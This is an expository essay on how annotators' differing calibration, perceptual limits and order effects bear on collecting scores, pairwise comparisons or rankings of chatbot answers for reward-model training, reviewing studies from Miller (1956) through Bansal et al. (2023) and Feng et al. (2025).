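A score from 1 to 7 tells a researcher more than a place in a ranking, provided that a 5 means the same thing whoever gives it and whenever they give it. Calibration is the relation between an annotator's scores and the quality of the candidates, and annotators differ in it. Suppose five people agree that moon answer A is the best, followed by B, C and D. They might still score the answers like this:

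| Annotator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Extreme | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Easily pleased | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Some annotators are lenient and score every answer a point higher. Some favor the ends of the scale, some stay near the middle, and some put everything near the top. The last two groups also lose part of the ranking, because they give equal scores to answers they can tell apart. An annotator's habits can change during a session, and a score can depend on what the annotator read just before.

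Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe calibration with a separate function for each annotator. If a candidate has quality *x*, annotator *j* reports

$$y = f_j(x)$$

The function *f_j* is unknown and is assumed only to be strictly increasing, so the same annotator always gives a better candidate a higher score. The lenient annotator in the table adds a constant, but the function can have any increasing shape. In one of Wang and Shah's examples, one reviewer's scores of 0.2 and 0.3 are equivalent to another's 0.1 and 0.9.

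The model leaves out ties, changes over time and honest disagreement about what makes a candidate good. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied such disagreement in reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and then give an overall score. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into an overall score, and compared each reviewer's overall score with that norm. In a simplified model of the conference, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if all reviewers had followed the norm. Asking for rankings wouldn't remove this disagreement, because reviewers who weigh the criteria differently will also rank papers differently.

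### How averaging can reverse two answers

Suppose a lenient and a strict annotator would score the moon answers as follows:

| Annotator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The budget lets each annotator score three answers. The lenient annotator scores B, C and D, and the strict one scores A, C and D. The averages are 4 for A, 6 for B, 3.5 for C and 2 for D. B's average is two points higher than A's, although both annotators prefer A.

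If both annotators rank all four answers, they give the same order, and leniency has no effect. If each ranks only the three answers they saw, the results are B, C, D and A, C, D. Both rankings are correct, but A and B each come first in one of them, and neither annotator has compared A with B.

Rankings of different sets can also mislead. If one annotator ranks A and B while the other ranks C and D, then C gets a first place and B a second, although both annotators prefer B to C. Averaging places is much the same mistake as averaging scores, except that the distortion comes from the strength of the competition instead of the annotators' leniency. The Bradley–Terry model takes the competition into account, but it can't compare B with C unless other rankings link the two sets. Candidates for different prompts are not normally ranked in the same set.

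Differences in calibration are therefore a reason not to compare scores between annotators, but a much weaker reason to ask for a ranking instead of four scores on the same screen. One annotator gives all four scores, so a researcher who distrusts the numbers can discard them and keep their order as that annotator's ranking. This leaves tied candidates unranked, and ties are common if annotators bunch their scores.

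### How many levels people can tell apart

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected experiments in which people identified tones, tastes or other simple stimuli by number. In one, listeners never confused two or three pitches and rarely confused four. They made frequent mistakes with five or more, even though the experimenter told them the right number after every answer. However many pitches the experimenter used, an answer contained at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to sort pitches into six classes without error.

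Other stimuli gave similar limits, such as five levels of loudness, four of saltiness and between 10 and 15 positions along a line. The average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. Miller noted that this fits psychologists' long-standing use of seven-point scales. When people judged the position of a pointer, letting them answer with any number from 0 to 100 instead of only the positions that occurred made almost no difference. Replacing a 7-point scale with a 100-point one may likewise give finer numbers without more information.

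Chatbot answers are easier to tell apart than tones because they differ in many ways at once, as faces do, and most people can recognise hundreds of faces. But in the experiments, each extra dimension added less than it would have on its own. Listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits of information, while the separate limits for pitch and loudness add up to 4.8. An annotator who gives one score for overall quality also has to reduce all the differences to a single dimension, so the lower limits for single dimensions may be the better guide.

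At Miller's limit of 2.6 bits per score, four scores could provide 10.4 bits, compared with 4.6 for a ranking of four, so the limit doesn't by itself favor rankings. But some of the variation in scores comes from the annotator's habits and the order of the tasks, which makes scores hard to compare between people and over time.

### The influence of the previous item

People can easily tell two neighbouring tones apart when they hear only those two, but they confuse the same tones when they have to identify them within a larger set. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) proposed that people compare each tone with the previous one rather than with a lasting internal scale. In their model, someone who has just learned that the last tone was number 4, and hears the next one as slightly higher, answers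 5.

Stewart and colleagues knew of no experiment of this kind without strong order effects. Responses shift towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones. If quality scores shift in the same way, B will get a higher score just after A than just after D, and a lower score if several good candidates appeared a few items earlier. The shift towards the previous item was stronger in an experiment with dim, brief stimuli, so it may also be stronger when candidates are hard to judge.

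Annotators seldom learn what the "right" score was, so they lack the feedback that people use in the model. But people's judgments are also pulled towards the previous item when they estimate magnitudes. Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong order effects when people sorted items into categories (*Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*).

Psychologists disagree about why the order of items affects people's judgements. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) objects that the relative judgement model predicts people's choices well but not how long they take. It also reports that people are more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model seemed unable to explain without getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this, although it underestimates the effect. *Relative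 judgement is relatively difficult* later presented two experiments as evidence against relative judgement. Order effects remain a problem for scores whichever side is right.

When four candidates are shown together, every annotator of that set compares the same four answers but still remembers earlier sets. In the 2019 experiments with GPT-2, scores reportedly drifted as annotators got used to a changing model. If annotators judge by recent examples, they may give a 5 in the first week and a 5 in the sixth to answers of quite different quality. Shuffling old and new outputs together makes the comparison between them fairer, because any drift then affects both.

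### When everything is extremely important

Survey researchers have compared ratings and rankings for decades. In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, asked people how important 13 qualities, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity, were in a child. A random third of respondents rated each quality on a five-point scale. The rest produced a partial ranking by choosing the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those.

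*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on this experiment, found that the two methods put the qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966 between the average ratings and average rankings. With hundreds of people in each group, differences in leniency had largely averaged out.

The two methods gave different results for individuals. In the rankings, parents who valued independent thinking tended to care less about obedience and good manners. In the ratings, the two sets of values went together, with a correlation of 0.678. All 13 ratings were positively correlated, and the report suggests that this was because people used different regions of the scale, so that someone who rated one quality highly tended to rate everything highly. Education, income and other characteristics of the parents accounted for 44% of the variation in values measured by rankings,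 but only 27% of the variation in values measured by ratings. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) likewise concluded from the 1980 survey that the methods agree about the group's order of preference but not about the structure of individual differences.

Some people hardly used the scale. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found that almost 10% of raters gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. To satisfice is to settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Less educated people differentiated less between the qualities. Parents differentiated no more than people without children, although the topic should matter more to them.

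Krosnick and Alwin then removed the people whose ratings varied least across values. In a model that allowed for a general tendency to give high ratings, the correlation between valuing independence and valuing conformity fell from −0.12 to as low as −0.47, closer to the trade-off seen in rankings. A year later, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), they took this pattern as a sign that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

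There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. Ranking creates a trade-off even where none exists, because one item can move up only if another moves down. If people ranked 13 qualities at random, the correlation between any two would be −1/12, and with four candidates it would be −1/3. Removing people whose ratings vary little also tends to lower the correlation, because those who remain draw sharp contrasts. This can happen even if the people removed answered sincerely, since a parent may really think that honesty and good sense are both extremely important.

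Researchers have not settled whether ratings or rankings are better. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, reported evidence that ratings are more valid. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed more studies and favored rankings as more reliable, but noted that ratings are quicker and that people enjoy them more.

An annotator can save effort by giving four chatbot answers a 6 each. A ranking without ties prevents this, but the annotator can still order the answers without thinking. With identical scores, the researcher can at least see that something may be wrong.

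### Subtracting each annotator's average

The simplest way to normalise scores is to subtract each annotator's average. In the worked example, the lenient annotator's average for B, C and D was 4.67, and the strict annotator's average for A, C and D was 2.33. After subtraction, A has 1.67 and B has 1.33, so A is first again. Dividing by the spread of each annotator's scores also corrects for narrow or extreme use of the scale. Neither step can separate answers that an annotator scored equally.

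Normalising works if annotators receive candidates of similar quality. If the lenient annotator had instead scored A and B, and the strict one C and D, then after subtraction A and C would both have 0.5, and B and D would both have −0.5. The false answer C would tie with A and beat B, because subtracting the averages would also remove the real difference in quality, not just the difference in leniency.

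The organisers of ICML 2012, a machine-learning conference, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful", according to its programme chair, John Langford, whom Wang and Shah quote. The quality of the papers assigned to each reviewer varied much more than the reviewers' scoring habits did. Most reviewers had seven papers or fewer and chose from only four possible scores, so a reviewer's average score was weak evidence of leniency.

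NIPS, a similar conference, had been correcting scores since at least 2002. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes the method, which treats a score as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *q_i* is the quality of paper *i*, *b_j* is the leniency of reviewer *j*, and *e_ij* is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Each reviewer had about four papers. The model assumes that leniency is usually close to zero, so it makes only small corrections when there is little evidence.

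Suppose leniency has a variance of 1, the other two parts have a combined variance of 4, and we ignore what other reviewers thought of the same papers. If a reviewer's scores average one point above everyone else's, the best correction is to subtract 0.2 points if the reviewer has scored one paper, 0.5 if four and 0.9 if forty. Subtracting the reviewer's average would remove the whole point however many papers they had scored. The people who decided on papers at NIPS saw both the original and corrected scores.

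Paid annotators may score hundreds of candidates, so a project can estimate their leniency far better than a conference can estimate its reviewers'. The project still has to assign candidates at random and check whether annotators' habits change. Adding or subtracting a constant won't correct the scores of an annotator who uses the scale unevenly.

### Using scores without knowing the calibration

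Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain usable information beyond their order even when researchers can't model their annotators' habits, contrary to the common view.

In their simplest case, two reviewers score one item each, and chance decides who gets which. Each reviewer has seen only one item, so a method based on rankings can only guess which is better and will be right half the time. Choosing the item with the higher score may do no better. If our lenient annotator gets A and the strict one gets B, the scores are 7 and 3, and this method correctly chooses A. If they swap, B gets 6 and A gets 4, so it chooses B even though A is better.

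However, the gap is four points when the higher score is right and only two when it is wrong. A's lead over B is *f*₁(*x_A*) − *f*₂(*x_B*) under one assignment and *f*₂(*x_A*) − *f*₁(*x_B*) under the other. Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$[f_1(x_A) - f_1(x_B)] + [f_2(x_A) - f_2(x_B)] > 0$$

Suppose two reviewers would both score item A above item B, but each scores only one of the items. If A leads under one assignment of reviewers and trails when the reviewers are swapped, its lead must be larger than its deficit. A wide gap between scores is therefore slightly more reliable than a narrow one, whatever the reviewers' scoring habits.

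Wang and Shah's estimator chooses the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(d) = \frac{d}{1 + d}$$

where *d* is the gap between the scores. Any strictly increasing *w* with values from 0 to just below 1 will do. With a gap of four, the estimator chooses the higher score 90% of the time. With a gap of two, it does so 83% of the time. It therefore picks A in 90% of cases under one assignment and 17% under the other, or 53% overall. Wang and Shah proved that the figure is always above 50%, even if an adversary chooses the reviewers' functions, and that this remains true when the scores contain random noise.

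The estimator needs randomness because any fixed rule does no better than chance in some cases. Always choosing the higher score is right only half the time if one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest. A rule that chooses the lower score for some pair of scores is wrong at least half the time if both reviewers are calibrated alike and give those two scores.

The same idea works for longer lists. Each reviewer scores two items, and the method first finds an order that agrees with every reviewer's ranking of their two items. It then applies the two-reviewer rule to neighbouring items whose order those rankings don't settle. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, this method recovers the complete order more often than any method that uses only rankings.

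The estimator's advantage over guessing can be tiny. If the lenient annotator's scores were 100 points higher than the strict one's instead of three, the estimator would be right 50.005% of the time. It is also less accurate than always choosing the higher score when reviewers are well calibrated. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, where quality ranged from 0 to 1, the estimator made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, while always choosing the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the estimator made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, while always choosing the higher score would have made as many as guessing.

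Wang and Shah limit their argument to careful work such as peer review. They write that in quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and that rankings are often easier and faster to give. Judging chatbot answers falls between these two kinds of work. InstructGPT's contractors spent minutes on a prompt, while some annotators spend seconds.

### What a ranking leaves out

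A ranking doesn't show whether any of the candidates is good. Scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4 give the same ranking as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all four explanations of the moon illusion were false, the annotator would still put one of them first, and the reward model would be trained to score it above the others.

A ranking also omits the sizes of the gaps between candidates. The step from B to C matters more than the step from A to B because it separates a correct answer from a false one. With many rankings, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate gaps from how often one candidate beats another. But these estimates reflect how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. If everyone finds A slightly better than B, the estimated gap will be as large as if everyone found B useless.

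Rankings don't put answers to different prompts on a common scale either, because the training loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. A developer therefore can't tell from the rankings whether the best answer about the moon is better than the best answer about tax law. This matters little if the developer only wants to choose between answers to the same prompt, but it is a serious problem if the aim is to find the prompts on which a chatbot fails or to discard every answer below a certain standard.

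### Anchors and graded preferences

A project can recover some of this information by adding an anchor, a candidate of known quality, to each set. The anchor could be an answer that experts consider barely acceptable. If the annotator ranks it first, the other candidates are all below that standard. Each prompt needs its own anchor, so quality levels can be compared between prompts only if the anchors are equally good. The anchor also gives the annotator one more answer to read, or takes the place of another candidate.

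Graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better", add information about the gaps. They also remove simple leniency. Suppose annotator *j* would score a candidate of quality *x* as *a_j x* + *b_j*, where *b_j* is leniency and *a_j* is larger for people who use the ends of the scale. The difference between two candidates is then

$$(a_j x_A + b_j) - (a_j x_B + b_j) = a_j(x_A - x_B)$$

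Graded preferences cancel out an annotator's leniency but not *a_j*, how widely the annotator spreads scores, so one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". They also don't replace anchors, because a graded preference between two terrible answers doesn't show that both are terrible.

Krosnick reports that ratings are more reliable and valid when every point on the scale has a verbal label, instead of only the two ends. The numbers on the scale can also shift the results, because people may interpret a scale from 0 to 10 differently from one from −5 to 5.

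A project can also ask for both a ranking and scores. In surveys about personal values, people who ranked the items before rating them bunched their ratings less than people who only rated them. InstructGPT's annotators rated first and then ranked.

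## Are people faster and more consistent when they compare than when they score?

People get through a set of items faster when they compare them in pairs than when they score each one, and on most tasks tested they also make slightly fewer mistakes. They are faster because pairing the items halves the number of judgments, while each comparison takes about as long as a score. The evidence on chatbot answers is weaker. In the best-known study, scores and comparisons led to different verdicts more than half the time, but people who used the same method also disagreed a lot.

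### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, describe seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to score or to compare, and paid each worker 20 cents. Scorers typed a number for every item, such as the age of each person in ten photographs. Comparers saw the same photographs in pairs and picked the older person in each pair.

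The other tasks were to judge how much of a box a circle filled, how far apart two American cities are, how many words in a paragraph were misspelled, how high a piano note was, how good an advertising tagline was, and how relevant a picture was to a search for "Internet".

To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. They paired consecutive items in the task and treated the one with the higher score as the winner. A tie counted as half an error, the average result of a coin toss. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers contradicted each other.

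The same experiments appear in Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, but with some different error rates:

| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, 2015 | Scoring, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
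| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The later figures are presumably corrections, and they are weaker evidence in favor of comparing. The most striking result in the first version, a 29-point gap for city distances, shrinks to 3 points. For taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing, scoring does slightly better.

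Some of the remaining gaps could be luck. Each group gave roughly 200 to 400 usable answers on ages, distances, spelling and piano notes. If we treat those answers as independent, the gap for piano notes is 2.3 standard errors, and the other three are at most slightly more than one. The gap for circles is much too large to be chance. So comparing clearly helped with two simple perceptual judgements, and may have helped a little elsewhere.

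The experiments come closer than most to testing the answer format by itself. In the search task, at least, scorers saw all 20 pictures while rating them, so comparers weren't alone in seeing more than one item. But comparers still had the advantage of seeing the two items in each pair side by side.

### Half the answers in about half the time

In the 2015 figures, comparers took 44% to 73% as long as scorers. These are median times for a whole task, though, and the comparing and scoring versions of a task required different numbers of answers.

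Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalysed six of the tasks and reported the totals. For the ten photographs, workers made 225 comparisons, and the researchers derived 275 more from scores. If each worker accounts for five pairs, there were 45 comparers and 55 scorers, or 100 people in total. The same calculation gives 100 for four of the other tasks and 97 for spelling. Each comparer therefore seems to have seen each item only once and given half as many answers as each scorer.

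| Task | Items | Time to compare | Time to score | Per comparison | Per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10 | 31 s | 70 s | 6 s | 7 s |
| City distances | 16 | 84 s | 144 s | 11 s | 9 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 316 s | 525 s | 79 s | 66 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 66 s | 134 s | 13 s | 13 s |
| Taglines | 10 | 251 s | 342 s | 50 s | 34 s |
| Search results | 20 | 105 s | 185 s | 11 s | 9 s |

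Comparing was no faster per answer than scoring on most tasks, and it was much slower on taglines. The table makes comparing look slightly slower than it is, because any time spent on the instructions is spread over half as many answers.

The times in the 2014 version are more favorable to comparing. For spelling, it lists 144 seconds for comparing and 525 for scoring. For distances, it lists 305 seconds for scoring. The 2015 version lists 316 seconds for comparing spelling and 144 for scoring distances, so the 2014 version seems to have swapped these two entries.

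The scoring group also produced more information. Scoring ten photographs puts them all in order, apart from ties, and so settles up to 45 pairs, whereas comparing five separate pairs settles only those five. Scoring the ten photographs took 70 seconds, while comparing all 45 pairs at six seconds each would take four and a half minutes.

With the four moon answers, this design would ask one annotator for four scores and the other for two comparisons, A against B and C against D. The experiments tested how people judge pairs and included no ranking, so we can only guess whether the same advantage holds for sets of four.

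### Why scores don't have to contain more information

One argument that scoring can never be the worse choice is that scores can be sorted into comparisons, but comparisons can't be turned back into scores. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information to it. On this argument, scores must contain at least as much information as comparisons.

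The theorem is correct, but it applies only to comparisons derived from scores. An annotator who is asked which of two people is older, rather than how old each one is, makes a new judgment. If people made that judgment by estimating both ages and comparing the estimates, their direct answers would be no better than the derived ones. Shah and colleagues found that the derived comparisons usually contained more errors than the direct answers, and concluded that people don't compare by scoring first.

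This fits psychological evidence that people can tell two tones apart far more easily than they can name either one. In the age task, an annotator might see at once that one face has more wrinkles without thinking about whether the person is 50 or 60.

The experiments show that scores can be less informative than comparisons, but not that they generally are. A direct comparison of two candidates can be more accurate than one derived from their scores, but a full set of scores still gives the researcher more information than a few comparisons.

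### How accurate comparisons have to be

Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparisons would give better final estimates. In their model, each item has a true quality, and a scorer reports that quality plus random noise. A comparer perceives the difference between two items' qualities, also with random noise, and reports only which item seems better.

Suppose there are *d* items and a budget of *n* answers, spread evenly. Each item then gets *n/d* scores. If the noise in a score has variance σ²_score, the average squared error of the best estimate, in the worst case, is

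$$\frac{d}{n}\,\sigma_{\text{score}}^2$$

With *d* = 10 items and *n* = 1,000 scores, each item's estimate is an average of 100 scores, so the squared error is a hundredth of the noise variance. For comparisons, the error is also proportional to *d/n*, but it is multiplied by the noise variance of a comparison and by a factor that accounts for the detail lost by comparing instead of scoring. The number of items and the budget therefore don't affect which method is better, as long as the budget is large enough. Comparing is more accurate if its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores.

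The theorem is much less precise about what "low enough" means. Under the bounds in the 2014 version, comparing is certain to be better only if its noise variance is less than an eightieth of the variance for scores, even in the most favourable case. Scoring is certain to be better only if the noise variance for comparisons is at least 5,000 times that for scores. Every realistic project falls between these two thresholds. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would require tighter bounds.

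Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the bounds, is to collect a few judgments of each kind on items whose true values are known and measure the noise directly. Chatbot answers seldom have a known true quality, so a project would have to use something like expert consensus instead.

The budget in the theorem is a number of answers, not hours of work. The two are roughly equivalent if a comparison takes about as long as a score, as it does in most of these tasks.

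Shah and colleagues add that accuracy depends on which pairs people compare. Comparing every pair equally often is as good as any other plan, up to a constant factor, and so is comparing every item with one fixed item, which would work like an anchor. A chain, in which people compare the first item with the second, the second with the third and so on, is worse because errors build up along it. They tested five plans on circles, ages and distances, with 140 workers for each task, and the chain generally did worst. When they extended their theory to choosing the best of several items, the number of items shown at once changed the error only by a constant factor. They left finding the best number to later work.

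### Five workers at a time

Real projects combine several people's answers, so the researchers also drew five comparers and five scorers at random, estimated the true values from each group, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the estimates to a common range and measured their squared error. They also compared the estimated order with the true order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one.

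| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparing gave a better order than scoring on all three tasks, from half as many answers. This is the strongest evidence for comparing, since it accounts for how much information each kind of answer contains. For spelling, where individual errors were similar, scoring gave slightly better estimates of the values themselves.

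But the result for distances is suspicious. Kendall's tau is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. At the 2015 error rates, a single scorer gets 20% of pairs wrong, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6, and the average of five scorers should do better. The reported tau of 0.09 corresponds to an error rate of about 46%, which is the individual error rate in the 2014 version. Both versions report the same results for the groups of five. Either the second version corrected the individual error rates but not this table, or a few wildly wrong distances distorted the averages. The latter would be an extreme case of poor calibration, and using medians could largely prevent it.

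### Testing for any difference at all

Rastogi and colleagues used the same data to test whether comparisons and sorted scores differ by more than chance. For each pair of items, they counted how often each item won under the two methods. They then shuffled the labels "compared" and "scored" among the answers many times and checked how often shuffling produced a difference as large as the real one.

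For all six tasks together, with 2,017 comparisons and 1,671 pairs of scores, this happened only 0.3% of the time. But the result may come mostly from a single task:

| Task | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Ages | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 0.083 |
| Search results | 0.187 |
| Piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.657 |
| City distances | 0.75 |

Only the result for ages is significant, even after correcting for six tests. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the three lowest values come from the tasks they consider more subjective, which might mean that people use different standards when they score and when they compare. That would matter for chatbot answers, but two of those three results could easily be due to chance.

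The test isn't very sensitive, because it treats each pair of items separately and each pair has few answers. It detected no difference for piano notes, even though the error rates differed by nine points. A difference between the two methods also doesn't show which is more accurate.

### Scores and comparisons of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran a similar test on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from spring 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. Annotators scored 1,000 responses individually from 1 to 7. Other annotators saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged each response or pair, and the main analysis combined three of their answers.

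The researchers call the second method "ranking", but it never involved more than two responses. The two methods also differed in both the number of responses shown at once and the kind of judgment requested, and we need to separate these effects. Scorers saw one response at a time and typed a number, while the other annotators saw two together and chose between them.

The scores and the choices gave different verdicts on about 59% of the pairs. The figure of 58% that the paper's introduction gives for people seems to have changed places with the one for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged the responses in the same two ways. The results for people break down as follows:

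| Verdicts from scores and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% |
| A winner by one method, a tie by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements therefore involve ties. Scores tied on 41% of pairs, while people who saw both responses called them equal on 31%. A high rate of tied scores is expected, since annotators gave about 80% of responses more than a 4 on the seven-point scale. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

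Even so, 40.6% is low agreement. Given how often each method produced each verdict, two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched 33% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is only about 0.11.

Differences between the annotators may explain this more than differences between the methods. Different people did the scoring and the choosing, 13 for each, so the two effects can't be separated. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between people using the same method. They compared one annotator's choice with the majority of three others, gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Giving half points in the same way when comparing scores with choices yields 40.6 + 22.5, or about 63%.

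So scores agreed with choices about as well as one person's choice agreed with other people's. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the comparison between methods combined three people's answers on each side, which should have reduced the noise. Changing the method may therefore have added some disagreement, but much of the 59% would probably have occurred without the change.

The two methods also disagreed most often where annotators had the least basis for deciding. Among pairs with different scores, the score gap was largest when annotators also chose the higher-scoring response. On pairs where the methods disagreed, the annotators who made the choices also disagreed more with each other.

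Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score and when they compare, but their examples conflict on which method favors denser responses. In the abstract, annotators gave higher scores to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss at length, the people who compared liked the denser response, while those who scored marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

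### Two scores on one screen

An appendix describes a third condition, the most useful one for separating the effect of display from that of answer format. Annotators saw two responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. The resulting verdicts differed from those based on individually scored responses on 58% of 500 pairs.

Here both groups gave numbers, and only the display changed. The disagreement was almost the same as when the display and the format both changed. One reading is that seeing the responses side by side causes the disagreement, and that it hardly matters whether the annotator then types two numbers or picks a winner. The other is that these annotators would have disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs whatever they were asked. Comparing joint scores with direct choices would help to decide between these readings, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

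### Models trained and tested with each method

The method could matter even if neither is more consistent, because developers use the judgements for training. Bansal and colleagues had too little human data to train a reward model, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements instead, training one model on its scores and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some scored the answers individually, and others compared them.

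| Answer selected by | Gain in win rate, people comparing | Gain in win rate, people scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

When people compared answers, the model trained on choices showed twice the gain of the model trained on scores, measured against an answer picked at random from the 64. When people scored answers, the two models' gains were practically equal. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours whichever model was trained on the same kind of feedback.

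The table supports only half of that claim. A win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points, so the score-trained model's 0.7-point advantage under scoring could easily be chance. The 5.9-point advantage in the other direction is harder to attribute to chance, but it could also arise if choices made better training data and scoring were too coarse to show it, since two answers that both score 6 count as a tie even if one is better.

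The choices also cost more to collect than the scores. The researchers spent $150 on about 25,000 scores and $600 on about 47,000 choices, because they showed the model every pair in both orders. They then had to drop the ties, which made up nearly half of the choices. A developer with a fixed budget would have had far more scores than choices to train on.

### Harder comparisons, 2025 and 2026

More recent work shows how much the consistency of comparisons depends on what people are comparing. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, mainly tested language models as judges, but they also had 20 graduate students judge the answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders.

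In the easy sets, the six answers came from models of very different ability, and the two students gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of pairs. In the hard sets, all six came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the students conflicted on 33.2% of pairs. A verdict could be a tie, so a conflict doesn't always mean the students chose opposite winners. The hard sets are closer to the usual situation in reward-model training, where annotators judge several outputs of one model.

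The comparisons also took much longer than the Mechanical Turk tasks, averaging 7.3 minutes for an easy pair and 10.4 minutes for a hard one. A hard task contained about 1,900 tokens on average. At 260 tokens a minute, the pace that Feng and colleagues assume for human labelling, a labeller would need just over seven minutes for that much text. If that is roughly right, the students spent most of their time reading, and changing the form of the answer could save only part of the remaining time.

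The study also gives some idea of how often separate comparisons fail to fit any ranking. The researchers counted how many of the 30 judgements on a question would have to change for all of them to fit a single order, with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 for easy sets and 6.5 for hard ones. Conflicts between students alone account for about 2.2 of these changes in the easy sets and 5.0 in the hard ones, because when two students conflict over a pair, at least one of their judgements has to change. That leaves almost none in the easy sets and about 1.5 in the hard ones for cycles and similar contradictions. Asking for a ranking, which rules out cycles, would have hidden very little in the easy sets and somewhat more in the hard ones.

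Close calls are also unreliable when the same person judges them twice. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often failed to repeat their slight preferences, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and almost certainly knew what they wanted.

Neither of these studies had people score the same answers, so they can't show whether scores would have been steadier. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods with models as judges. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons matched best, agreeing on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones. Differences between judges can't explain the mismatch, because the same model gave both the scores and the comparisons, but identical scores for similar answers may account for some of it.

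## What happens when people mark only the best and worst of four?

In best–worst scaling, an annotator marks only the best and the worst item in each set, which in a set of four shows the order of five of the six pairs. Combining many overlapping sets produces more repeatable scores than averaging ratings from a scale, at least for words, short phrases and faces. But the best-known test probably overstates this advantage, and the method saves much less effort when the items take long to read.

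Jordan Louviere developed the method in 1991. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), he built on work from the 1960s by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce, for whom the Plackett–Luce model is partly named.

### The pair left over

If an annotator marks answer A as best and D as worst, the only pair left unranked is B and C. An annotator can choose the best and worst in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so the two marks provide at most 3.6 bits of information, compared with 4.6 for a full ranking and 2 for choosing only the best.

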